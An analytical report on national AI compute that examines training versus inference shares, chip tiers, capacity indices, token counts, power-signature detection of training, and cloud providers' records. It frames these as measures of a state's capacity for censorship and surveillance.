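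Anthropic uses a smaller share of its compute to serve customers. From January to June 2026, its computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent of this, down from at most 44 per cent a year earlier. Free use of Claude took up to another 7 per cent, and at least 66 per cent went to training, research and Anthropic's own use. Anthropic's own use includes inference, such as when its engineers ask Claude to write code, so inference must account for more of the spending than serving customers does. Anthropic also said customers wanted more compute than it could provide, so the customer share partly reflects how much it chose to withhold from them.

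Epoch AI estimated in May that the largest developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's operational AI chips at the end of 2025. Its more recent estimates for the five add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38 per cent of the total if 16 million were running, but about half if installation delays kept the total to 12 million.

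Much of the rest probably runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Meta may have used about half its AI compute for recommendations in mid-2025. A government able to order a platform to change its recommendations could use that compute for propaganda without taking any chips from frontier laboratories.

### The argument for equal shares

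Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* also gives a theoretical reason to expect similar amounts of training and inference compute. According to the paper, a developer can keep its model's performance constant while using ten times as much training compute and a tenth as much inference compute, or the reverse. A developer that starts with 1 unit of training and 100 of inference can therefore move to 10 of each, cutting the total from 101 units to 20. Moving further in the same direction would not reduce the total any more.

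The exchange rate doesn't have to be one to one. Suppose saving β orders of magnitude of training costs α orders of magnitude of inference. The total is lowest when:

training share = α ÷ (α + β)

inference share = β ÷ (α + β)

A small move along the trade-off between training and inference changes training compute in proportion to β times its current amount, and changes inference compute in the opposite direction in proportion to α times its current amount. Total compute is lowest when the decrease in one equals the increase in the other, which happens when the ratio of training to inference is α to β. With Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate, α is 1.4 and β is 1, so training should take 58 per cent of the compute and inference 42 per cent. For one to be ten times the other, either α or β would also have to be ten times the other.

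OpenAI's even split between research and inference doesn't clearly confirm the argument, because it includes all research, not just final training runs. If final runs took about a tenth of research compute in 2025, as they did in 2024, they used only about 5 per cent of OpenAI's total, while inference used 50 per cent. Counting the experiments is reasonable, since they also improve the models, but the argument then holds only if experiments offer a similar trade-off with inference, which it doesn't establish.

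The argument also barely applies to a state that downloads its model, because someone else has already done the training. Such a state would minimise its own costs by using nearly all its chips for inference and the rest for fine-tuning. Even a state that trains its own models can't assume the trade-off will continue indefinitely. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers could run out of ways to reduce inference compute by training more.

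### Why other estimates say two thirds

The consulting firm Deloitte predicts in its *2026 Technology, Media & Telecommunications Predictions* that inference will have a much larger share, two thirds of all AI compute by 2026. The share was one third in 2023, according to Business Today (2026). Deloitte defines inference as "the running of AI models".

Deloitte's figure covers the whole AI industry, while Epoch AI's even split covers only OpenAI. If the five leading laboratories use 40 per cent of the world's AI compute and devote half of it to inference, everyone else would have to devote 78 per cent of theirs to inference to bring the total to two thirds. That is plausible for companies that mostly rank posts or run other people's models, although Epoch AI doesn't estimate their split.

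The definitions differ too. OpenAI's split and Anthropic's accounts classify computing by its purpose, but Deloitte's definition could also cover any work that involves running a model, whether or not its training is finished. The category of several common activities therefore depends on which approach an analyst takes.

| Activity | Classified by purpose | Classified by what the chips do |
|---|---|---|
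| Answering customers | Inference | Inference |
| Helping the developer's own staff | Usually research | Inference |
| Writing rollouts | Training | Inference |
| Writing synthetic training data | Research or training | Inference |
| Small training experiments | Research | Mostly training |
| The first stage of the final run | Training | Training |

For assessing a state's power over its population, a chip's purpose matters more than the type of calculation it does. A chip generating training rollouts isn't being used to monitor anyone, even though it does almost the same calculations as a chip processing people's messages. But an analyst estimating how much surveillance a state could carry out in an emergency should also count the chips used for rollouts and experiments, because the state could reassign them.

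### Chips that can't easily change jobs

Some chips, most clearly Nvidia's H20, are much better at one use than the other. The H20's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is 148 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the H800 (LMSYS, *Together with SGLang*, 2025), but it has 96 gigabytes of memory to the H800's 80. Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, runs H20s on a very large scale.

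In the 90-day training example, 100,000 H20s would complete about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a sixth of the H100s' total. The gap would be smaller if the government used the chips to run models. In LMSYS's test, a server with eight H20s processed 16,500 input tokens per second and generated 5,700 output tokens per second. Those speeds are about a third and a quarter of the H100 servers' speeds, although the H20 test used longer inputs. H20s are therefore mostly inference chips, but a large enough stock of them could still train a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B. They would also be useful for generating rollouts while faster chips updated the parameters.

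Slow links between chips are a smaller obstacle. The H800 matches the H100's peak speed but has slower memory and links, so Denain and Wu assumed training would reach only 15 to 35 per cent of that peak. DeepSeek nonetheless uses H800s for both training and inference.

Too little memory is harder to overcome. Running a model with 10 billion parameters at 8-bit precision takes about 10 gigabytes for the weights. Training it usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 160 gigabytes, because the chips must also store corrections to the weights and running averages of earlier corrections. A T4, the small chip named in the Hikvision police contract, has 16 gigabytes. One T4 could run the model, but training it would take at least ten, constantly exchanging data over slow links. The processors in cameras are even less suitable for training. Deloitte expects specialised inference chips to become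 more common, which will probably add to the number of chips that can't train large models.

Contracts can also tie chips to one use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on a stock of chips that may be as large as a quarter of OpenAI's, and OpenAI may be unable to move those chips to research. A government could override such a contract on its own territory, but it couldn't make a weaker chip like the T4 perform like an H100. Almost any chip that can train a large model can also run one, but many chips that run models are nearly useless for training them. The number of H100s and similar chips in a country therefore limits how much it can train, while its inference capacity also includes its weaker chips.

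## How can a country's inference capacity be measured separately from its training capacity?

Some chips can run models but are nearly useless for training them, so one way to measure the two capacities separately is to look at which types of chip a country has. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, did this for public clouds, where any customer can rent computing power. In October 2023 they checked the websites of six leading providers, three American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). They recorded which Nvidia chips each provider offered in each "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centres in one area.

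### Sorting countries by their best chip

The rule classifies a country by the best chip that a customer can rent there. A country counts as suitable for training if any of its cloud regions offers the A100 (from 2020) or the H100, and as suitable only for inference if the best chip available is the V100 (from 2017). Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately from China, and 101 of these regions offered at least one of the chips.

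| Best chip on offer | Number of countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A100 or H100 ("Compute North") | 17 | United States, China, Japan, India |
| V100 ("Compute South") | 13 | Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland |
| None, despite having cloud regions | 9 | Finland, Norway, United Arab Emirates |

The last nine countries, together with all those that had no cloud region, make up what Lehdonvirta and colleagues call the "Compute Desert".

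China had 27 regions with these chips and the United States had 22. But the H100 was available in eight American regions and no Chinese ones, and the A100 in 18 American and nine Chinese regions. Export controls explain China's older chips, but not why most other countries had older chips too. Experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggested that providers put their best chips in a few very large sites because developers can send training work abroad without losing much speed. Voice assistants and similar services work better when the servers are close to their users, so providers spread inference chips more evenly.

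The main weakness of the census is that it doesn't count chips. A single region with a few dozen A100s would put a country in the Compute North. None of the ten experts could or would say how many chips any region had, though they generally thought American regions had more of each type. The census also leaves out Google's own TPU chips, private clusters and government computers. Finland is in the Compute Desert, for example, but hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD chips.

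Countries in the Compute South don't necessarily have the most inference capacity. Every country in the Compute North can use its A100s to run models, and most of them have V100s as well. The classification shows which countries lack training-grade chips, but not whether Brazil or Japan has more inference capacity.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has adopted the method. According to OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, the 2023 data put 13 of its members in the training group and four in the inference-only group. The OECD has since replaced the manual search with automatic queries to the providers' systems. It now counts availability zones, the smaller units that make up a region, and sorts chips into four tiers:

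- Tier 1 chips, such as the A100 and H100, can train, fine-tune and run models.
- Tier 2 chips, such as the V100, can fine-tune and run them.
- Tier 3 chips, such as the T4, can only run them.
- Tier 4 chips, such as the Tesla P4, aren't suitable for AI work.

Each zone gets the tier of its best chip. If a provider adds one server of H100s to a zone full of T4s, the whole zone moves from Tier 3 to Tier 1. The OECD's list of providers also doesn't yet include Huawei, which probably matters a lot for China.

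Any rule of this kind gets out of date. The V100 was Nvidia's best chip when it came out, and the OECD now considers it fit for fine-tuning, so a country could move out of the inference-only group without buying anything. The A100 is still in the top tier, but each one delivers about 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, so a developer would need almost 580,000 of them to match Grok 4's training run in 100 days. A few A100s in a public cloud are no longer evidence that a country could train anything close to a frontier model.

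The lowest tier is even less helpful for judging political control. Huawei and Megvii's system for detecting Uyghurs ran on the Tesla P4, according to the IPVM document described earlier. Police can still use old chips to recognise faces, although the P4 is too slow for the current commercial uses that the OECD presumably has in mind. An index that gives those chips no weight will miss some of the cheapest surveillance.

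### Weighting chips by how well they run agents

A count of H100-equivalents accounts for the number of chips, but it rates each chip by its peak speed, which poorly predicts how well it runs an AI agent. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate based on its new Inference Performance Index, which scores a chip by how many agent requests it can serve at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the workload. The model has already processed 262,000 tokens of context and cached the results. It then handles about 1,000 new tokens for each request, much like an agent taking one more step in its work on a long file.

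SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes a benchmark built from real sessions that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, agreed to share. The median request had 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens.

With contexts this long, memory is often a bigger problem than arithmetic. Llama 3.1-405B, the large open-weight model from the earlier examples, stores about 258,000 numbers for each token of context. At 8-bit precision, each number takes one byte:

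- 262,000 tokens × 258,000 bytes = about 68 gigabytes
- 68 gigabytes ÷ 3.35 terabytes per second = about 20 milliseconds

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one agent's cache would nearly fill it, leaving little room for the model. The chip also has to read the whole cache for every token it generates. That takes about 20 milliseconds, while the arithmetic that uses the cache would take only about 2 milliseconds at peak speed.

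Fast links between chips matter for inference because the model and its caches have to be spread over several chips, which exchange partial results many times for each token. A GB300, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, has about twice the memory of the older H200. Fast links also connect 72 chips in a GB300 rack, compared with eight in a typical H200 server. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 has eight times the H200's inference capacity, although its advantage in peak 8-bit speed is much smaller.

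From the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold on this index, with a 90 per cent range of 4.2 to 5.1. Peak 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips accounted for about 73 per cent of the inference capacity in mid-2026 but only 50 per cent of the peak compute. For the same peak compute, they could therefore serve about 2.7 times as many agents as the average of all other chips:

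- Blackwell: 73 ÷ 50 = 1.46
- All other chips: 27 ÷ 50 = 0.54
- 1.46 ÷ 0.54 = 2.7

A country with only Blackwell chips could therefore run almost three times as many agents as a country with none, even if both have the same number of H100-equivalents. Export controls that keep a country from buying the newest chips may limit its use of agents more than the usual figures suggest.

This growth will probably slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the growth of the whole stock. Epoch AI also expects the next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, to multiply capacity per chip by about 2.2 instead of eight.

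The index estimates the hardware's potential throughput, which can be well above its actual throughput. When Epoch AI checked its predictions against Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput, iXBT reports. If all chips fell short by half, comparisons between countries would still hold. But the index ignores how mature the software is, and chips that few developers write software for, possibly including China's domestic chips, could fall short by more.

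Direct tests can reduce this uncertainty. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware, replays recorded programming sessions on a real system and increases the number of agents until responses become too slow. Its *All articles* gives the main result as agents per megawatt of measured power. An analyst who knew how much power a country's data centres used could multiply the two numbers to estimate how many agents the country could run, if most of the chips were of a type that had been tested.

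Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, is a simpler alternative. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the total bandwidth of AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year and reached 70 million terabytes per second, about as much as 21 million H100s. The calculation requires only sales figures and each chip's specifications, but Epoch AI has to estimate how Nvidia's sales divide between the H100 and the H200, which has faster memory, because Nvidia reports them together. Memory bandwidth also doesn't account for the links between chips.

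New chip designs are making all of these measures harder to use. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that operations per second and bandwidth are becoming inconsistent units as designs diverge. Taalas, for example, builds particular models directly into its chips. Such chips could greatly increase a country's inference capacity without adding any training capacity.

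The index suits agents that work through a citizen's records or a ministry's files, but it is not a general measure of a state's capacity for control. A censorship model that reads a 30-token message and outputs one word barely needs a cache, and a small vision network needs even less memory. For those tasks, the 2.6-fold growth in peak compute is probably a better guide than the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity.

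### Counting the tokens a country uses

Governments can also measure inference by the number of tokens used. Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, said in August 2025 that the country's daily use had passed 30 trillion tokens by the end of June, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024. That figure is now well over a year old, and current use is probably several times higher.

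Thirty trillion tokens is about 21,000 per person per day, or seven times as many as in the 100 daily messages of the censorship example. The computing this took is hard to estimate. The table applies three rates from earlier in the report to the 30 trillion tokens.

| Assumed system | Tokens per chip per day | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| A model with 10 billion active parameters, mostly reading, at 40 per cent of an H100's peak | 1.7 billion | 17,000 |
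| DeepSeek's own service in February 2025, on H800s | 240 million | 125,000 |
| OpenAI's estimated rate in late 2025, in H100-equivalents | 40 million | 750,000 |

The highest estimate is more than forty times the lowest, mostly because models differ. A text filter with 100 million parameters uses about 2 × 10⁸ FLOP per token, while Llama 3.1-405B uses about 4,000 times as much. If every platform in a country replaced a large model with a small filter, the platforms would use far less compute to process the same number of tokens. Models also split text differently, so the same Chinese sentence can be more tokens for one model than for another.

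How an agency counts cached text can matter just as much. In a typical session described by SemiAnalysis, the last request reuses 234,900 tokens from the cache, reads 1,600 new ones and writes 390. An operator would report about 237,000 tokens if it counted everything, but about 2,000 if it left out the cached ones. A country's total could therefore rise quickly as people start to use agents, even if its chips were doing only a little more work. Liu gave a single total that didn't separate input from output or cached text from new text.

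Comparable figures from other countries are scarce. DeepInfra (2026), an American cloud company that runs open-source models, says in a press release that it processes nearly 5 trillion tokens a week, or about 0.7 trillion a day, but this claim is unaudited. Epoch AI's estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI covers tokens that GPT-5 generated, and much of GPT-5's use was outside the United States. Neither figure is close to a national total for the United States.

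Token counts also leave out much of the computing that matters for control. Face-recognition networks don't use tokens, so a country could use them to watch every street without raising its official count. And a token count measures how much people used models rather than how much they could have used them, so it would leave out a government's hundred thousand idle chips.

One way to avoid some of these problems is to choose a single model and calculate how many tokens all the chips could process if they ran nothing else. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* does this with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model. The result measures capacity, and the tokens are comparable because they all come from the same model. Epoch AI also found that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If that continues, few chips will be idle, and a government that wants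 more inference for its police will have to take it from other users.

### One large site or many small ones

Where the chips are matters much more for training than for inference. Suppose two countries each have 400,000 H100s. One has them all in a single linked cluster, and the other has forty separate sites with 10,000 chips each. At 3 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, the largest run that each could complete on one site in 100 days, or 8.6 million seconds, would be:

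- One large site: 400,000 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 8.6 million = 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP
- One of forty sites: 10,000 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 8.6 million = 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

| | One site of 400,000 chips | Forty sites of 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 100-day training run | 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| For comparison | Twice Grok 4 | Two thirds of Llama 3.1-405B |
| Tokens per day with a large model | 16 trillion | 16 trillion |

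The first country could train a model with forty times as much compute, but both could process the same number of tokens. The second might even be better at surveillance, because it could analyse video in the province where the police recorded it. If each country had 10 million cameras sending 2 megabits per second, the first would have to bring 20 terabits per second to a single place.

The largest known AI data centre is the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. At that capacity, it could complete a training run of about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than three times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

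A ceiling on training capacity based on the largest site can be too low, because one training run could span several sites. Epoch AI has outlined a run that would use 10 gigawatts of power across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. It expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first, because that is easier. But a government that couldn't build or hide one site that large might link smaller ones anyway. Forty sites of 10,000 chips each would be harder to combine than a dozen giant ones, but linking ten of them would raise the ceiling tenfold.

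Reinforcement learning also makes distance less of a problem, because separate sites can generate the trial answers and send them to a central cluster, which updates the model. If generating these answers takes 35 per cent of the chip time, as in the earlier Grok 4 example, the second country's best site would only have to do the other 65 per cent, so its largest run could be about 50 per cent larger.

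For most control tasks, the second country wouldn't need to raise its ceiling. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1-405B as a censor takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and one of the country's sites could do more than 20,000 times that much in 100 days. The ceiling matters if the country wants its own frontier model, for instance because foreign developers have stopped publishing theirs.

### Whose inference is it?

A national total can't show who uses the chips or what for. In Xinjiang, police have used AI heavily and developers have planned large data centres. The reported customers for the new centres are commercial, but the older Urumqi centre analysed police video, at least until its builder said it had changed to other work.

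Almost all of Xinjiang's estimated inference capacity would come from the new data centres, which together with those in neighbouring Qinghai would have more than 115,000 H100s or H200s. By the earlier estimate, the Urumqi centre's video analysis in 2018 would take only two or three H100s, so the computing with a documented security use would be a tiny part of the total.

A data centre's commercial customers are also weak evidence that the police won't use it, because the police would need only a small part of its capacity. By the same calculation as in the earlier censorship example, a model with 10 billion active parameters would need about 45 H100s to read 100 messages a day from each of Xinjiang's roughly 26 million people.

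Even if commercial customers used 99.9 per cent of the planned chips, the remaining 115 could run every message through the model about two and a half times. A customer list would have to be nearly complete to rule that out. But because this takes so few chips, Xinjiang's police don't need the new data centres to read people's messages, so building them doesn't show an intention to do so. A large commercial data centre would be much more useful to the police for running a general model on every camera, which takes far more chips.

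The largest possible training run also depends on how the chips are divided. If developers spread 115,000 chips evenly over the 39 planned data centres, each would have about 2,950. One such data centre could complete a training run of about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, a fifth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. If developers linked all the chips in one place, they could complete a run of at most about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time, more than half the compute used to train Grok 4.

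Ownership doesn't determine who benefits either. A government may have power over its companies abroad as well as at home. Lehdonvirta and colleagues mention the US Cloud Act of 2018, which lets American law enforcement demand data from American companies wherever the data centre is. A country in the Compute Desert can also rent chips from a foreign cloud and use them to watch its own citizens, although the provider or the provider's government could cut it off.

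### Two indicators

A small set of numbers could improve on a single count of H100-equivalents. The most useful pair would probably be the largest training run a country could complete on one linked cluster in 100 days, and the number of tokens per person per day that all its chips could process with a fixed open-weight model.

training ceiling = chips in the largest cluster × useful FLOP per second per chip × 8.6 million seconds

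inference capacity = tokens per day from all chips, running the fixed model ÷ population

The second indicator needs a fixed workload as well as a fixed model. Ideally, it would have separate figures for short messages and long agent sessions, because newer chips have a much bigger advantage in long sessions. Tokens per chip should come from tests on real hardware where possible. For face recognition, frames per second would be a better unit than tokens.

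Uncertainty about smuggled chips makes China's inference capacity hard to estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. At 40 million tokens per H100-equivalent per day, the rate estimated for OpenAI, China could process about 57,000 tokens per person per day. But Epoch AI's range for the smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the estimate of the other chips is right, China's total is between 1.6 million and 2.9 million H100-equivalents, and its inference capacity is between 46,000 and 83,000 tokens per person per day.

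| Source of error | Training ceiling | Inference capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled or undeclared chips | Large if they are all in one cluster | Almost twofold for China |
| Real speed below modelled speed | Depends on links and software | About twofold in the Kimi K3 check |
| Age of the chips | Smaller, if peak speeds are known | Up to about threefold for agents, if the estimate uses peak speed |
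| Training across several sites | Could raise it severalfold | None |
| Cameras and phones with their own chips | None | Missing entirely |
| Chips rented abroad | Missing | Missing |

An advantage of the training ceiling is that very large sites are hard to hide. An analyst can estimate a site's chips from its power use, but the conversion is rough. New Carlisle uses about 1,600 watts per H100-equivalent. In January 2026 the world's stock of more than 15 million H100-equivalents needed over 10 gigawatts, or around 700 watts each, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The two ratios could differ because the chips differ or because only one includes cooling and other equipment. Using the wrong ratio would make the chip estimate wrong by a factor of more than two.

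Inference capacity is harder to measure because it includes many small sites. Missing a provincial police server room would barely change the national total, but that room may be used more to control people than a far larger data centre that runs commercial chatbots. An analyst who wants to predict control would therefore also need to estimate how much of the capacity the security services use or could take over. Procurement contracts like those from Hikvision and the school in Yanqi are the best public evidence of this, though they cover only a small and probably unrepresentative part of the total.

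## Can outsiders tell whether a data centre is training or running models?

Chip counts show a country's computing capacity, but not how it is using that capacity now. An observer could in principle tell training from inference by electricity use, because the two make chips draw power in different patterns. In 2026, three research teams showed that software can distinguish them using power readings and similar data. But all three teams assumed access to the chips or the building, and were looking for hidden training, not surveillance.

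### Why the two look different

A chip that trains a model repeats three steps: the forward pass, the backward pass and an update of the weights. The update never happens when a chip only runs a model. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the update is the easiest step to recognise. During the update, the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so its arithmetic units have little to do and its power use briefly drops.

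Large clusters also have a slower cycle, lasting about a second, in which all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange their corrections. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) relies on published measurements in which calculation fills 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle and power falls by about 30 per cent during the exchange.

The swings add up because the chips move in step. Suppose the power of each of 10,000 chips fluctuates by 200 watts:

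- In step: 10,000 × 200 watts = 2 megawatts
- Independently: √10,000 × 200 watts = 20 kilowatts

When chips' power draws fluctuate independently, the fluctuations mostly cancel out, so the total fluctuation grows only with the square root of the number of chips. This is roughly what happens in a data centre that serves a chatbot. Requests arrive whenever users send them, and the mix of requests on each chip changes at every step. Reading a new prompt briefly raises a chip's power draw, but these increases come at random times.

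### From a single chip to a whole building

Gargiulo and Kulp took the closest look. They clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. Of their 930 five-second recordings, 680 were of 17 open-weight language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, during inference and three kinds of training. The other 250 were of 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip.

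Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier first decides whether a recording shows AI work and then whether that work is training. It sorted recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. Accuracy changed little when they kept only one measurement in 256, so a much cheaper instrument might be enough. But all the data came from one chip, and they say they don't know how well the method works on others.

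In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, rather than a probe. They collected nine of these readings once a second and tested nine chip models, from a laptop card to the B200, in systems of one to eight chips. They say they ran 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 others. However, one of their tables lists 16 others, and neither version adds up to their stated total of 162.

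The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and mistook about 3 per cent of the other work for training. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted classifiers to one data-centre chip and tested them on another, accuracy was usually above 90 per cent. It was lower between data-centre chips and gaming cards. That would matter for small police systems, which might use gaming cards as the school in Yanqi did for face recognition.

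Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated the power use of whole data centres, because companies don't publish detailed measurements for large facilities. In each simulation, one large job uses 90 per cent of the peak power available for AI, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. To tell whether the large job is training or inference, the detector looks for a power rhythm of about one cycle per second. In real clusters this rhythm speeds up or slows down when a chip overheats or a link gets congested, so the detector tracks it as it changes.

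The detector needs only two meter readings a second. In five-minute recordings, it found at least 96 per cent of openly run training and raised false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without a large training run. That rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run, so an inspector would want to combine many recordings before accusing anyone.

The simulation is the weakest part of this evidence. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and had no real measurements to check it against. They also assumed that one job dominates the site. A data centre would be harder to classify if a government used half of it for training and half to run models for its police, and they didn't report results for an even split.

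All three teams also tested attempts to disguise training and caught most of them. Kimpson and colleagues found that the attempts hardest to detect would require 93 to 267 per cent more computing.

### A chatbot or a camera network?

None of the three detectors can distinguish inference for a camera network from inference for a commercial chatbot. Their designers wanted to enforce limits on training, so they put all inference in a single permitted category.

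| Study | Inference in the data | What an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 17 language models | A probe on the chip's power cable |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 264 runs of language models, 49 of image classification, 39 of other models such as speech recognition | Readings from each chip that the owner can't falsify |
| Kimpson and colleagues | One simulated language-model service | A meter on the building's power supply |

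Rahman and Tajdari's data include image classification and speech recognition, which police could use to monitor camera footage and phone calls. But their classifier is not designed to distinguish these tasks from a chatbot. They cite another system, WAVE, that identifies families of inference workloads with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy. Its measurements increase running time by 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, so nobody could leave it on in a working data centre.

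Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to check whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. The inspector records the chip's current while it does the declared work, and a detector later raises an alarm whenever the current looks different from those recordings. The test used one H200 chip running a very small language model, whose declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and idling. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the detector flagged all of the prompt reading.

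If the same model looks that different when reading and writing, a face-recognition network would probably be distinguishable from a chatbot, although Kimpson didn't test one. A sensor might even show that a service reads far more than it writes, but that wouldn't be enough to identify it as a censorship filter, because spam filters and programming agents also read more than they write.

An inspector could learn from an alarm only that the chip had done something undeclared. Training and non-AI work got similar scores in Kimpson's tests, so the inspector couldn't use the score to tell which of them had caused the alarm. The recordings also have to cover everything the operator normally does, over several days. When Kimpson used recordings from a single run, the detector rejected 29 per cent of the same work on other days. A cloud provider that runs hundreds of models for its customers would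 have to record each one.

Electrical measurements probably can't reveal whether a model is being used for surveillance if the same model also serves ordinary users. A chip does nearly the same calculations when an officer asks the model whether anyone in a photograph is handing out leaflets as when a tourist asks it which building is in the background. Rahman and Tajdari present it as an advantage that their method reveals nothing about the data a customer is processing. This is an advantage for cloud customers, but someone investigating political surveillance needs to know what that data is.

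A data centre's power use at night might hint at what it is doing. People use chatbots less at night, but cameras record around the clock, so power use that stays steady overnight would fit a camera network. It would also fit a training run or a company that does its routine processing at night.

A data centre analysing camera footage could have a pattern of power use that looks like training. Kimpson and colleagues note that some inference is periodic, for instance when chips repeat the same steps together to process a large stored batch. If a police system collected one frame per second from every camera and analysed them all at once, its power use might rise and fall once a second, which is within the range their detector searches. This pattern would be less distinct if the cameras sent their frames at slightly different times.

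### Getting access

All of these methods need equipment or trustworthy data from inside the site. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would need physical access and probably a permanent presence. Rahman and Tajdari's method doesn't require anyone to visit with a probe, but it works only if the chips have protected counters and sign the data they send. Otherwise, an owner who controls the software can falsify the data. Kimpson and colleagues propose a single meter on the supply cable, which is the least intrusive option, but the operator must not have access to it.

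Governments may have a reason to accept such inspections from each other, since each gets to inspect the other in return. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss how the United States and China could check that both were keeping to a treaty. They conclude that this is probably feasible with strong political will and some participation by the inspected countries. A government that monitors its own citizens gets nothing comparable in return for letting outsiders examine its police computers.

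Even a government that accepted inspections under such a treaty would only have to show that it wasn't doing a large training run. By the earlier estimate, reading 100 messages a day from each of 1.4 billion people would take about 2,400 H100s, so a site with 10,000 could do that and still pass the inspection.

One of the options Scher and Thiergart find most promising is a physical limit on how much data can move in and out of small groups of chips, such as 128 at a time. The chips could still exchange enough data to answer text requests, but not enough to take part in a large training run. The limit would work well against secret training, but it would leave the chips fully usable for text censorship. It might hinder video surveillance, which requires much more incoming data.

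Observers outside the site can learn much less. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, and that power consumption roughly indicates how much computing it does. Heat probably changes too slowly to show a one-second training cycle. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the amount of hidden computing that a given power record allows, but the limit does not identify the type of computing.

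### What a cloud provider knows

Cloud providers already have much of the information an inspector would want. According to Ansari, they record which chips a customer rents, for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power and network capacity they use. A customer who rents thousands of closely linked chips for three months is probably training a large model, while one whose use rises every morning and falls every night is probably running models for users. Ansari thinks these records are usable now because providers already need them for billing.

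Network traffic could help to pick out a camera network. Suppose one customer runs a chatbot that handles a trillion tokens a day, at about 4 bytes per token, and another analyses 100,000 cameras that each send 2 megabits per second:

- Chatbot: 10¹² tokens × 32 bits ÷ 86,400 seconds = about 370 megabits per second
- Cameras: 100,000 × 2 megabits = 200,000 megabits per second

The cameras produce more than 500 times as much traffic. A video-sharing site would also produce a lot, so the provider has to know who the customer is as well. If a police ministry were receiving video from 100,000 places at once, the provider could easily recognise it as surveillance.

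Microsoft's investigation of the Israeli military is the best test of such records so far. In August 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit this. The company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with help from a technical consultant, according to its *Statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025).

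That September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the investigators had used the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and had not looked at the customer's data (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). These records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including details of the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then shut off some of the ministry's subscriptions.

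So business records were enough for Microsoft to act without reading anything its customer had stored. But the investigation began because people talked to the Guardian. Smith thanked the newspaper and said that some of its sources had information Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft already had the business records, but apparently nobody had drawn the same conclusion from them before the article appeared. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblowers to be among the more effective ways of checking what a government does with AI.

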